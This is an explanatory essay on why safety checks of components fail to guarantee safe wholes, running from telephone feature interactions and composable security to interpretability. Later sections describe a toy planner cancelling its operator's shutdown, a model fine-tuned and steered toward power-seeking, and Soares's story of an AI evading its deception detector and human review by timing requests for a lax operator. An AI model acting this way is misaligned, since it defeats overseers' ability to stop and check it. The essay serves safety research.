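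The same combination of services can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. Suppose Alice forwards calls to Bob, and Bob forwards calls to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should follow Bob there. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on vacation, and Carol is Bob's secretary, Alice's calls should stop at Bob's phone. The settings are identical in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from them alone which behavior is correct.

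### Causes and detection

Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, collected typical interactions and sorted them by three main causes, since problems with the same cause may have the same solution. "IN" stands for intelligent network, a design meant to speed up the introduction of services.

- One service violates an assumption behind another. Screening works only if the number dialed is also the number reached.
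- The network gives services too few ways to communicate. A telephone keypad has only a few keys, so two services may use the same one. A traveler who pays by credit card to check voice mail may press # as a voice-mail command, and the credit-card service will end the call.
- Services run in several places at once, which causes problems of timing. Alice may ask for a callback from Bob's busy line just as Bob asks to return Alice's call. Once the lines are free, both services dial at the same moment and find the other line busy, and this can happen again and again.

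Au and Atlee used the benchmark to test a method for detecting conflicts automatically. They described each service as a state machine, a list of possible states and the events that move the service from one to another. A program combined the machines and checked every state the combination could reach for conflicts. It found 11 of the 23 interactions, and Au and Atlee expected it to find four more once it was complete. Of the other eight, seven involved services they couldn't describe in their notation. The program missed the last one, the callback problem, because the descriptions left out how long things take.

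Searching every state also takes a lot of computation when services are combined. A group of calls had about 200 possible moves between states with three-way calling alone, about 1,000 with call waiting alone, and more than 5,000 with both. The number grows most when the services have little to do with each other, because their steps can then occur in almost any order.

Engineers can look for conflicts at design time, before anyone installs the services. Calder and colleagues found that many projects first filtered out combinations that were unlikely to conflict and then examined the rest closely. Writing exact descriptions of the services was useful in itself, because engineers had to state assumptions they had left vague. But a result about a description is useful only if the description matches the working system.

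Engineers can also detect conflicts at run time, during live calls. One method uses a feature manager, a program that monitors network messages. In a version by Marples and Magill, the manager flags a possible interaction whenever more than one service tries to handle the same event. It tries out the possible responses, undoes them and selects one by a fixed order of priority. This works even for services that nobody has described in advance, but the manager must select a response immediately, with little information. Many run-time methods just end the call, which Calder and colleagues defend as reasonable because losing a single call does little harm.

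After a decade of research, the reviewers could not give a simple verdict. On a pessimistic reading, the problem was still unsolved. Most experiments had used interactions that researchers already knew about, although entrants in two contests had found unexpected ones. Researchers did understand the problem much better, but it was getting harder because governments were opening telephone networks to competing suppliers who kept the details of their services private. The reviewers expected that it would soon be impossible to know even which services existed.

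### How many conditions a failure needs

Nobody can test every combination of conditions, but this matters less if most failures depend on only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure. For example, the count is two if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes.

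They analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of three other kinds of software. One covered 15 years of recalls of medical devices in the United States. Of 342 recalls involving software, only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. The other two were early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, give the percentage of failures that each number of conditions was enough to trigger:

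| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| up to 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it. If that holds for some kind of software, testing every combination of up to six conditions will find as many failures as testing every possible combination, at least when each input has only a few possible values.

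The savings are enormous because one test covers many combinations. Take a device with 20 inputs that each have 10 possible values. A complete test would need 10²⁰ runs. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the inputs and 10,000 ways to set each group of four, which makes about 48 million combinations. But every run sets all 20 inputs and therefore covers 4,845 of these combinations at once. With no overlap, 10,000 runs would be enough, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be needed in practice. For t-way combinations of n inputs with v values each, the number of runs grows in proportion to

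vᵗ × log n

Adding inputs therefore costs little, while testing larger combinations quickly becomes expensive.

Testing only pairs is common but risky. In a later set of failures from network security software, a single condition triggered 17% of the failures, and one or two conditions triggered 62%. These figures include only failures that someone noticed and described well enough to count the conditions. A failure that needs ten conditions would be rare and might be missing from the data. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that even testing all four- to six-way combinations does not guarantee finding every defect.

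The method is also weaker when the order of events matters, as it does in a telephone call and did in the lander.

The numbers may be low because programmers write simple conditions. The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues reports that, of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on one or two. A neuron in a language model often depends on thousands of numbers at once, so there is no comparable reason to expect a limit of six in a neural network.

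Compact test sets would not carry over easily to neural networks either. For on-off inputs, such a set typically turns each input on in about half of the runs. Only a tiny fraction of the features that Templeton and colleagues found were active at once, so a run with half of the features on would reveal little about how the model normally behaves.

### Promises that depend on assumptions

Engineers can state the conditions under which each part works instead of testing more combinations. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. Before combining two parts, engineers check that each part's guarantee makes the other's assumption true, which they can do without looking inside the parts again.

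The screening example fails this check on paper, before anyone makes a call.

| Service | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The call goes to the number that the caller dialed | The caller never reaches a number on the list |
| Forwarding | The customer has supplied a working number | A call to the busy line goes to that number |

The forwarding guarantee contradicts the screening assumption. Au and Atlee's model includes a similar condition, which requires screening to have checked any number Alice is connected to. The condition is false when Bob's phone forwards the call to Carol, because screening checked only Bob's number.

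Engineers could repair the design by making forwarding submit each new number to the caller's screening service before connecting the call. Screening would then need only the weaker assumption that it sees every number in advance. When Alice dials Bob, forwarding would submit Carol's number and screening would reject it. However, forwarding could no longer guarantee to forward every call.

Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose each of two exchanges guarantees to send only valid numbers as long as it has received only valid numbers. If both start correctly, neither can send an invalid number, because the first invalid number would have to come from an exchange that had received only valid ones. But suppose each exchange instead guarantees to reply once the other has replied. Then both can wait forever without violating their guarantees. Circular reasoning is safe in the first case because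 it rules out a first error, but it cannot show that an event will eventually happen.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Confidentiality can fail in the same way. In an example from Zave, Bob corresponds with Alice through a remailer, an email service that hides his real address. Bob then goes on vacation and turns on automatic replies. The remailer forwards Alice's next message to Bob's real address, and the automatic reply goes directly from that address to Alice, revealing Bob's identity.

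In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) presented a confidentiality property that survives when systems are connected. McCullough later showed with Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, why a weaker property called deducibility security does not survive connection. Deducibility security requires whatever an ordinary user sees to be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs, so the user can't rule any of them out.

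A hypothetical system A receives secret messages and can send them at any time. It sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even. A is secure on its own because a user who sees "odd" can't tell whether A received an odd number of messages or received an even number and sent one extra. System B is also secure on its own, and works the same way except that it receives the "stop" signal instead of sending it.

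The two services are now connected so that each receives the secret messages that the other sends, and A's "stop" signal goes to B. If n secret messages pass between them, and A and B receive x and y more from outside, A announces whether n + x is odd or even, and B announces whether n + y is. For example, if n is 3, x is 1 and y is 0, A announces "even" and B announces "odd". The user then knows that at least one secret message came from outside, because otherwise the two announcements would match. The user could learn nothing about x from A's announcement alone because n was unknown, but n cancels out when the user compares the two announcements.

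This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that several small leaks can combine into a large one. They trace the failure to a secret message that reaches B just before the "stop" signal. The message changes B's announcement, and B has no chance to send another message to hide the change.

McCullough's stronger property, restrictiveness, closes this gap. It treats part of a system's internal state as public, meaning that an ordinary user may know it, and requires three things:

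- the system accepts every input at any time, so that a refusal cannot reveal anything
- if two states have the same public part, they still match after receiving the same public inputs, whatever secret inputs arrive as well
- two such states can produce the same public outputs, and they still match afterwards.

B violates the second condition, because a secret message changes whether its count is odd or even, and this count determines a public output.

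The proof that connecting two restrictive systems produces another restrictive system goes one message at a time. It starts with two versions of the connected pair that differ only in their secrets. If a system in one version sends a public message, its counterpart in the other version can send the same message. The receiving systems then get the same public input, so their public parts still match. Secret messages leave the public parts unchanged. No step can create a public difference, so the connected pair is restrictive.

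McLean (1994) showed that another property, separability, also holds when systems are connected. It requires secret and public activity to be completely independent, which *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* calls unrealistic for practical systems. Engineers can also restrict how systems are connected instead of restricting the systems themselves. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that a related property, under which secret inputs do not affect what ordinary users see, still holds after connection if there is no feedback between the systems. This proof does not apply to A and B, because each sends messages to the other.

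### Learned features have no written promises

All the design-time methods need a requirement for each service and a list of the messages that services can exchange. Telephone companies often documented their systems poorly, but someone had decided what each service was for. A neural network's features develop during training, so no one specifies what each feature is for or designs the interfaces between them.

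Suppose we write a promise for each of the two features in the AND unit, which stand for a hurried user and a money transfer. "Hurry" does not suppress the fraud warning if "transfer" is off, and "transfer" does not suppress it if "hurry" is off. Both promises are true, but neither includes a guarantee that its feature will be off when the other is on, so an assume-guarantee check would reject the combination. The activation test clears both features only because the auditor forgets that each promise assumes the other feature is off.

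An auditor could look for such assumptions by experiment, but would have to search millions of features for the ones that matter. The search is harder because a transformer has no designed interface between its components. In the telephone network, call waiting disables automatic callback through a single message, the busy signal, which an engineer can look up. A transformer's components, by contrast, communicate through the shared residual stream, which a sparse autoencoder captures only in part, so even a complete set of guarantees about its features would not cover all of that communication.

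Run-time detection needs less prior knowledge. However, Marples and Magill's warning sign, two services responding to the same event, would be useless in a language model because hundreds of features respond to almost every token. A monitor would need another way to tell a dangerous combination from a normal one.

McCullough's result suggests that a better test of single components would have to cover how each one responds to every input in every state. Restrictiveness covers all of these responses, which is why it still holds when systems that satisfy it are connected. Steering a feature on a sample of ordinary prompts covers only the states that those prompts produce.

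## Agency and goals built from parts that have neither

Enumerative safety is an attempt to learn what a neural network's features do after training, by listing them all and judging each one. Telephone engineers could usually find out what a service was for because someone had decided it in advance. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes inferring that a model is safe because all its features are safe and suit the task, or unsafe because at least one feature is harmful or does something unknown. It traces the idea to an Anthropic paper on toy models of superposition, the storage of features as overlapping patterns across neurons.

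### What a complete list would prove

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains the appeal of listing all of a model's features. People want to be able to say that a model will never lie, or never manipulate anyone. Machine learning researchers usually measure average performance on a set of examples, which can't show that a model will never do something. Testing every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. But the model handles all those prompts with the same limited set of features, so researchers who had the full set could go through it and perhaps reach a conclusion about all the model's behavior.

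Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. It also has to involve more than checking that no feature represents lying, because a model can represent lying without lying. A more careful version is a claim about connections, such as that the features for deception take no part in certain circuits. An auditor needs to know the circuits as well as the features to check that claim.

Both versions depend on the list being complete, and it isn't obvious what "complete" means. Suppose a model recognizes three colors and three shapes. A sparse autoencoder could describe this with six features, one for each color and one for each shape, or with nine, one for each combination. If the model does something harmful only in response to a red triangle, only the list of nine has an entry for the trigger. A longer list is not always better, though, because a sparse autoencoder with room for one feature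 per training example could reconstruct all the activity without explaining any of it.

When features break up in longer lists, researchers call it "feature splitting" and often treat it as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a single true set exists. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one, and different ways of dividing a network may likewise suit different purposes. This view of science is reasonable, but it creates a problem for an auditor who has to certify that a list of features is complete.

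Enumerative safety also requires that people can judge each entry. Some useful components may have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program that repeats a step five times keeps a count, but a count of 3 need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a feature like that, reading the texts that activate it would probably not reveal its function.

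Knowing what a component does may not be enough to tell whether it is dangerous. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides the model's ability to write malware when it detects that a regulator is inspecting the model, a second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and directs them to emergency care. An auditor should want to remove only the malware circuit.

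### The argument from transistors

Even if an auditor had a complete list of a network's parts and could judge each one, finding every part harmless would not prove that the whole is harmless, as an everyday example shows.

People can understand a system's parts and know exactly how they fit together without understanding the whole. A transistor, for example, is a switch that lets current through when the voltage at one of its terminals is high. Engineers know how to wire transistors into a processor, write programs for it, and train a neural network with those programs, but they still don't understand what the trained network is doing.

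A system made of mere tools can be more than a tool. A transistor has no aims and no model of the people around it. If a computer can run an AI that pursues goals and deceives people, then transistors and wires can form a system that does both, although none of them does either alone.

Inspecting an AI's transistors one at a time would not show whether the AI is safe. Engineers can build any digital logic from copies of one simple gate, NAND, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. The gates in a processor follow the same rule whether the computer is running a word processor or a virus, so an auditor who checked each gate would approve both programs. Some people propose hiring thousands of researchers to interpret one small circuit of a neural network each. This raises the same problem, because someone would still have to work out what all the findings imply about the network.

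Features are more informative than gates because models differ in their features. We can learn more about a model from a feature for software vulnerabilities than about a program from a NAND gate. The argument is therefore strongest for very small parts and weakest for a system with only one part, which is exactly as safe as that part.

Defenders of part-by-part methods reply that, in the cases in between, safety depends on the number of parts and the quality of their interfaces. A small number of modular parts with few unexpected interactions is more likely to form a safe whole. People have also built some very large systems that they can understand, such as chip factories and the Linux kernel, an operating system core with tens of millions of lines of code.

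Some invented numbers show how much interfaces could matter. Suppose each pair of parts that can affect each other has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous together, independently of the other pairs. With m such pairs, the chance that none is dangerous is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ᵐ

| Number of parts | Every pair can interact | Each part interacts with 10 others |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 99.95% |
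| 1,000 | 61% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 95% |

A system of 10,000 parts is almost certainly dangerous if every part can affect every other, and probably safe if each part affects only ten others. A transformer may be closer to the first case because its components share the residual stream, although many pairs of features probably have little effect on each other.

The transistor argument shows that harmless parts cannot guarantee a harmless whole, since one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. It does not show how likely a network with harmless features is to be dangerous. Defenders of part-by-part methods accept the argument, but think people can choose to combine parts in ways they understand. Critics doubt that anyone understands even factories and operating systems well enough to give firm guarantees about them. Neural networks are even harder to understand, because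 nothing in training favors an understandable result.

### A chess program with no stored reason

Some interpretability researchers doubt that every piece of knowledge or goal in a network has its own feature. They cite the example of a chess program that works by tree search.

The program tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions, in the simplest case by counting the pieces. Each of its own moves gets the score that results from the opponent's best reply, and the program plays the move with the highest score. Here is a search with two moves and two replies to each:

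| Program's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture a pawn | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| Retreat the queen | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Capturing the pawn gains the chess program 1 point, but one of the opponent's replies then wins its queen, worth 9, so the program retreats. A spectator might say that it saw the trap. Its components are a procedure for listing legal moves, a piece counter, and rules for finding the largest and smallest of a set of numbers, and none of them represents a trap or the queen's safety. An auditor could see from the stored scores, −8 for the capture and 0 for the retreat, that the program ranks the retreat higher. The reason for that ranking is the search, which in a real game could involve millions of positions.

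DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero combines tree search with a neural network that evaluates positions. Researchers can read some of these evaluations from inside the network, but much of the program's strength comes from the search.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticized the assumption that a system can use knowledge only if some part of it encodes that knowledge. A formula in a spreadsheet is represented explicitly, because someone can point to where it is stored. Knowledge or a goal is represented tacitly when a system's behavior expresses it but no single part of the system encodes it.

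One reason to think some knowledge must be tacit is that explicit representations need something to use them. Suppose a chess player chooses a legal move by consulting a mental chessboard. We then have to explain how the player chooses a legal move on the mental board. A stored rule about knights would help only if something could apply it, and a second stored rule about how to apply the first would raise the same question. At some point the system must do the right thing without looking anything up.

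Ordinary software can have tacit knowledge too. Suppose a program finds faults in electronic circuits and checks the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. While it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, because otherwise it would not have reached that step. But an auditor who searched its memory might find no record of this, because the information is in the order of the steps.

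Goals may be tacit in the same way. The opposite view is that a mind stores its beliefs and desires as sentences in an inner language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the common metaphor of a "belief box" and a "desire box". A sentence is in the desire box if the mind uses it as a desire, combining it with beliefs to produce actions. If a network worked like this, an auditor could find its desire box and read its goals.

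A bacterium moves toward food, repairs damage and divides. Together these behaviors spread its genes, although none of its molecules represents that outcome and no part of it stores desires. Whether or not we call this a goal, the bacterium reproduces very effectively, and an infection is just as hard to stop.

Searching for features is still useful despite these examples. Researchers have found many explicit representations inside networks, and finding one is enough to prove that a network represents something worrying. But enumerative safety requires an exhaustive guarantee. It concludes that a network does not pursue a goal because no component represents that goal, which is valid only if every goal has a component. The chess program and the bacterium show that some systems pursue goals that no component represents. They are weaker evidence about language models, and even a researcher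 who uses the chess example would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

### One variable, several or none

Strategic deception involves an intention, and an intention could be related to a network's mechanisms in several ways.

An auditor's job is easiest when a behavior depends on a single internal variable. The refusal direction described earlier is close to this case. A measurement of how strongly it is active can largely replace the description "the model has decided to refuse". *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar direction in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It controls how long the reasoning will be, and the model sets it after reading the question but before it starts writing.

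An intention could also depend on several variables. Strategic deception, for example, seems to require a model of the world, a model of what the user believes, some representation of the AI's own situation, and an aim that lasts long enough to plan for. Each of these may have several parts. The network may also use different mechanisms for the same intention depending on how the user phrases a question.

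A probe cannot easily distinguish one variable from several. Olah gives the example of an image model that detects dog heads. The layers just before the detector have features for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on one of those layers can combine these features to predict very accurately whether the image contains a dog's head, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog-head feature. A successful probe for deception could likewise be combining several ordinary features.

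Finally, an intention might not correspond to any particular set of variables. An analogy is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, an on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off in the next step. One pattern of five on cells, the glider, reappears one cell away diagonally every four steps. Observers can follow the glider across the grid and predict where it will go, but the cells never move and the rule includes nothing about movement.

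Some interpretability researchers suggest that it might be a category mistake to look for the part of a network that contains an intention. The phrase comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor who is shown a university's colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the university is. The visitor has already seen it, because the university is the way those places are organized.

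Critics find this claim too strong, because some mechanism must produce the behavior, even if nobody can describe it briefly. In the worst case the mechanism is the entire network, and narrowing it down to half the network would already be progress. Researchers can also learn a lot about particular states, such as refusal, without a general theory of how intentions relate to mechanisms.

The researchers who raised the possibility mostly agree. They still think it would be a mistake to look for the part that holds an intention if the intention belongs to the whole network, but they are mainly concerned that safety plans often assume every dangerous state will have something like the refusal direction. This more modest point is convincing, because a few clear examples of single directions do not show that deception has one, especially since researchers are more likely to find the states that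 are easy to locate.

Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, although both concern the same state of affairs. So even if every relevant idea has its own feature, a feature for "the house is on fire" could contribute to a warning or to a plan for arson. To tell which, an auditor would have to know how the rest of the network uses the feature. Williams and colleagues say that researchers have hardly investigated how networks might represent the difference between belief and intention.

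Beliefs raise a similar problem. Information inside a network counts as a belief only if the network uses it to produce appropriate behavior. Philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein proposed four such requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. An auditor may therefore find something only partly like a belief, which makes it harder to tell whether the model is lying.

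### How a planner can seek power without a power component

Power-seeking is a good candidate for a tacit goal because it can follow from planning for almost any other goal. For example, suppose a simple planner has seven hours and one computer to translate documents. Each hour, it can either translate 10 documents per computer or use the hour to request another computer, which always arrives. It compares all 128 possible schedules and chooses the one that translates the most documents.

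Requests are most useful early on. If the planner makes k requests and then translates for the rest of the time, the total number of documents is

10 × (1 + k) × (7 − k)

| Requests | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 70 | 120 | 150 | 160 | 150 | 120 | 70 |

The planner therefore spends its first three hours acquiring computers.

Now suppose the operator will switch everything off after four hours unless the planner spends one hour canceling the shutdown. With this third action, there are 2,187 possible schedules. The planner can translate at most 60 documents if it allows the shutdown. Canceling leaves six hours for requests and translation, which is enough to translate 120, so the planner cancels the shutdown.

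The planner has gained resources and freedom from interference because they help with its task, which fits the definition of power-seeking. Its components are a table of actions and their effects, a document counter, and a procedure that compares schedules. The planner tracks how many computers it has, but no component marks having more computers or staying switched on as desirable.

An auditor could test each component. The document counter is harmless, and the procedure that compares schedules could just as well plan a bus route. Ablating the "cancel the shutdown" entry in the action table would prevent the cancellation, so an auditor who was already testing the right situation would find that entry. But the entry only describes what an action does. If the counter rewarded using as few computers as possible, for example, cancelling the shutdown would not improve the score. If it counted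 sorted photographs instead of translated documents, the planner would choose the same schedule, as long as the numbers were the same.

The result also depends on the deadline, which is an input, not a component. With a one-hour deadline, the planner only translates. With two hours, requesting a computer doesn't change the total, and with three or more, it increases the total. An auditor who tested the planner only on one-hour jobs would never see it acquire anything.

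Instrumental convergence is the tendency for very different goals to favor the same intermediate steps. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) cites two formal treatments, *Optimal policies tend to seek power* by Turner and colleagues (2019) and a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramár on trained agents.

A small example shows the basic idea behind the 2019 result. An agent can go left, where there is one possible outcome, or right, where it can choose among three. If we draw a value for each of the four outcomes at random from the same distribution, the most valuable outcome will be on the right three times out of four. So under most goals the agent does best by going right, which keeps more options open, even though none of the goals includes having options.

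The argument counts all ways of assigning values to outcomes, including bizarre ones that nobody would choose. Developers reward things they can observe, such as points in a game, and these rewards are a small and unusual selection of the possibilities, so we can't infer from the count how likely a real AI is to seek power. The translation planner's behavior doesn't depend on this count, because its goal is fixed, but it does depend on the numbers chosen for the example, and the planner would simply translate if a request took five hours.

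A trained network might still develop an explicit power component. Comparing thousands of plans takes a lot of computation, and a network has a limited number of layers. If extra resources were often useful during training, the network could learn a shortcut, such as a feature that rates situations with more resources as better. An auditor might find that feature. The planner example shows only that power-seeking does not require such a component.

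### Looking for a power-seeking direction

When Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with its power-seeking features, the model's output changed in ways that matched the features' labels. The team thought a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits the features belong to.

An independent researcher looked for a power-seeking direction in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model. The researcher first filtered out openly malicious examples from a set showing a scheming, power-seeking character in a workplace, then trained two of the model's 64 layers on 6,000 examples. Another language model scored the model's answers from 1 to 100 for covert power-seeking and for open misalignment, meaning clearly malicious or unsafe intent. The original model scored low on both. Across five kinds of situation, including shutdowns and scarce resources,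 the trained model averaged 54 for power-seeking and 46 for open misalignment.

The researcher found the direction by subtracting the original model's average activity in each of the two layers from the trained model's. Adding this difference to the original model at normal strength changed very little, but at three and five times that strength, the power-seeking scores rose sharply. When asked at the highest strength what it would do as ruler of the world, the model first described wise and just leadership, then controlling the narrative and silencing critics.

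Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so the existence of this direction is not evidence of a power component. The effect of steering is better evidence because it shows that the direction is related to the behavior. But at normal strength, steering with the direction could not reproduce what the training had done. The missing part may be changes that vary from prompt to prompt, which averaging would remove.

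The researcher added the direction to the original model but didn't remove it from the trained one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model's behavior depended on it. The researcher had also trained the model to seek power, so the results don't show what an auditor would find in a model that acquires resources only because its plans for other tasks require them.

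## Deception assembled from ordinary problem-solving steps

The translation planner acquired computers although none of its components marked power as desirable. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares uses a thought experiment to argue that an AI could come to deceive people in a similar way. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He wrote the essay after meeting researchers at large AI companies who thought they could probably just train an AI not to be deceptive.

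That plan has two well-known problems. Developers may not recognize the early signs of deception inside an AI, so they can punish only deception visible in its output. If they punish the internal signs, the AI may learn to deceive in ways their tools can't detect. The essay describes a third problem, which can arise even when an AI has an internal detector that stops deceptive thoughts.

### A laboratory that responds slowly

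In the story, an AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory staffed by people. Its developers trained it against deceptive output, which gave it a detector that cuts off any line of thought leading toward deception. The AI follows many lines of thought at once, some of which supervise others.

The trouble starts when the AI batches its experiments. Sending many together is more efficient than sending them one by one, so the AI adds a queue of experiments to the instructions it is already writing. This is ordinary good planning, but it makes the instructions longer than any the AI has sent before.

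The AI then simplifies its plan to look for flaws. A detailed plan for one soldier to attack a battalion may look sound until someone reduces it to "one soldier attacks a battalion." The AI reduces its own plan to "send a very long set of instructions" and remembers that a long set once caused errors in a computer, so it adds redundancy. Any careful engineer would approve of this habit, and training has recently rewarded it twice.

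Because the check was useful, the AI repeats it in more depth. It finds that long instructions lead to delays, and that the delays grow faster than the length. By extrapolation, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that this batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. In reality, people are reading the long instructions and deciding whether to reject them. Three safety measures prevent the AI from seeing this as harmless:

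- The detector cuts off thoughts about human review, because they could lead to deception.
- The AI has no memory of rejected instructions. Its developers withheld those cases so that it would not treat interruptions as failures.
- The developers trained it to avoid serious accidents, so it cannot accept even a small chance of losing the laboratory.

Each measure is sensible alone. Together they make a routine review look like a catastrophe that the AI has to prevent.

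The AI next treats the delay as an obstacle, as any useful problem solver would. In one line of thought, it tries to shorten the instructions without dropping experiments. In another, it compares past instructions with their delays, hoping to reword whatever slows the laboratory down. It finds that unfamiliar instructions take longer than familiar ones, and that delays vary with the kinds of questions the operators ask that day. Its next thoughts would be about the operators, so the detector cuts them off and the work stalls.

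A supervising process checks why the task stalled, as it would for any task. Its only information is that a line of thought produced some interesting correlations and didn't follow them up, so it schedules the follow-up. When that stalls too, it tries translating the problem into another form. This habit is harmless in arithmetic, where someone can share a basket of apples among three friends by counting the apples and dividing by three. The AI usually translates problems into graphs, which are points connected by lines, with a number on each line. It has used them to play strategy games and to route traffic through networks.

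In the new graph, some points represent the operators, and some numbers represent how carefully they check the AI's work. A brute-force search finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long batch only after about a dozen much shorter requests. The detector does not trigger because it has never been used on graphs.

### The same plan in numbers

Suppose such a search can use the facts that it is Monday, that a less careful operator works on Thursdays, and that a series of short requests makes the long batch look familiar.

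| Route | Days before sending | Days of delay after sending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the batch now | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait until Thursday | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Send short requests until Thursday, then the batch | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Any route-finding program would choose the last row. The same numbers could come from a delivery company deciding when a truck should leave to avoid traffic, so an auditor would have to find out what the numbers stand for to tell whether the program is avoiding traffic or human review.

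The graph represents the operators and their habits, but in a form that the detector doesn't recognize. An auditor who could read the graph might catch the plan. This would be easier than finding the chess program's reason for retreating its queen, which the program didn't store anywhere.

It is debatable whether the plan is strategic deception. If the short requests lead the operators to believe the long batch is routine, the AI has caused a false belief because doing so serves its aim. If Thursday's operator is simply less careful, the AI has only evaded review, which is closer to power-seeking.

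In the story, once the AI has a solution, the supervising process translates it back into laboratory terms to find out why the original work stalled. Everything translates easily, so the AI was not missing any knowledge. The AI then discovers that it cannot think normally about certain topics and sets out to fix this, which makes the detector an obstacle.

Soares calls the story unlikely and too specific, and expects real AIs to reason in stranger ways. But an AI that solves hard problems must organize its thinking somehow, and he argues that any other practical set of habits would have its own vulnerability.

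### The argument in four premises

Without the story, the argument has four premises:

1. Deceiving the operators would in fact help the AI achieve its immediate aim.
2. A capable AI combines general habits of thought in new ways, including ways that never came up in training.
3. A detector that recognizes deception in one description of a problem can miss it in another.
4. Developers cannot solve this by penalizing new combinations, because an AI that cannot combine its habits cannot solve new problems.

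If all four premises are true, an AI can have only harmless habits and a detector that works in familiar situations, and still end up deceiving people. The premises are empirical, but the essay supports them with the story and general reasoning instead of experiments.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the task, the oversight and the AI's aims. In the laboratory, avoiding review helps because review causes delay, but there would be no such gain on a task that nobody reviews.

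The second premise is plausible for any AI that can do original engineering, but how often dangerous combinations occur will vary between systems. Soares warns that these combinations could appear suddenly even though training changes an AI gradually. The AI might develop its habit of simplifying problems on many harmless tasks and apply it to human review only once the habit is fully formed. Developers who had seen no deception until then would have little evidence about how the AI would behave afterward.

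The third premise depends on how well detectors generalize, and some generalize well. The vulnerable-code probe that Barez and colleagues describe worked even on a trigger that wasn't in its training examples, but translation into a graph is a much bigger change. The essay compares this translation to the way people who would refuse to stab 100 civilians in a lineup might still drop a nuclear bomb that kills tens of thousands.

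Researchers could test the fourth premise by measuring how much ability an AI loses after its detector is extended. A detector that reacted to graphs might make the AI worse at strategy games, in which players routinely hide their plans. A narrower detector might do less damage but also catch less deception.

The argument also depends on the AI having enough opportunities to evade the detector. Suppose each new combination of habits has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of evading it. After 1,000 combinations, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and after 5,000 it is over 99%. If a better detector reduces the chance for each combination to one in a million, the chance of at least one success after 5,000 is only about 0.5%. The risk therefore depends on how often a detector misses deception, not just on whether it ever does.

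In an extreme case, the AI decides that a problem is too hard and writes another AI to solve it. If it doesn't copy its deception detector into the new AI, the new AI may be deceptive. Omitting the detector requires no thoughts about misleading anyone, so it doesn't trigger the original detector.

The parts in this argument are habits, and a single habit could be spread over many features and attention heads. An auditor who tested the habits one at a time would see shorter queues, fewer errors and better solutions. Removing the translation habit would stop this plan, but only an auditor who knew about the laboratory example would know to test its removal. Even then, another habit might let the model evade the detector.

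### Why such an elaborate route?

In a comment on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI's easiest way around the detector would be a graph instead of something far more mundane. Soares called this a fine question and left it open.

The AI could also split the long batch into short instructions simply because it notices that short ones get faster results, without ever thinking about the operators. A much less capable AI could do this, so the problem might arise sooner than the story suggests. But developers could detect the problem more easily, for example by slowing down the review of long instructions and checking whether the AI starts sending shorter ones.

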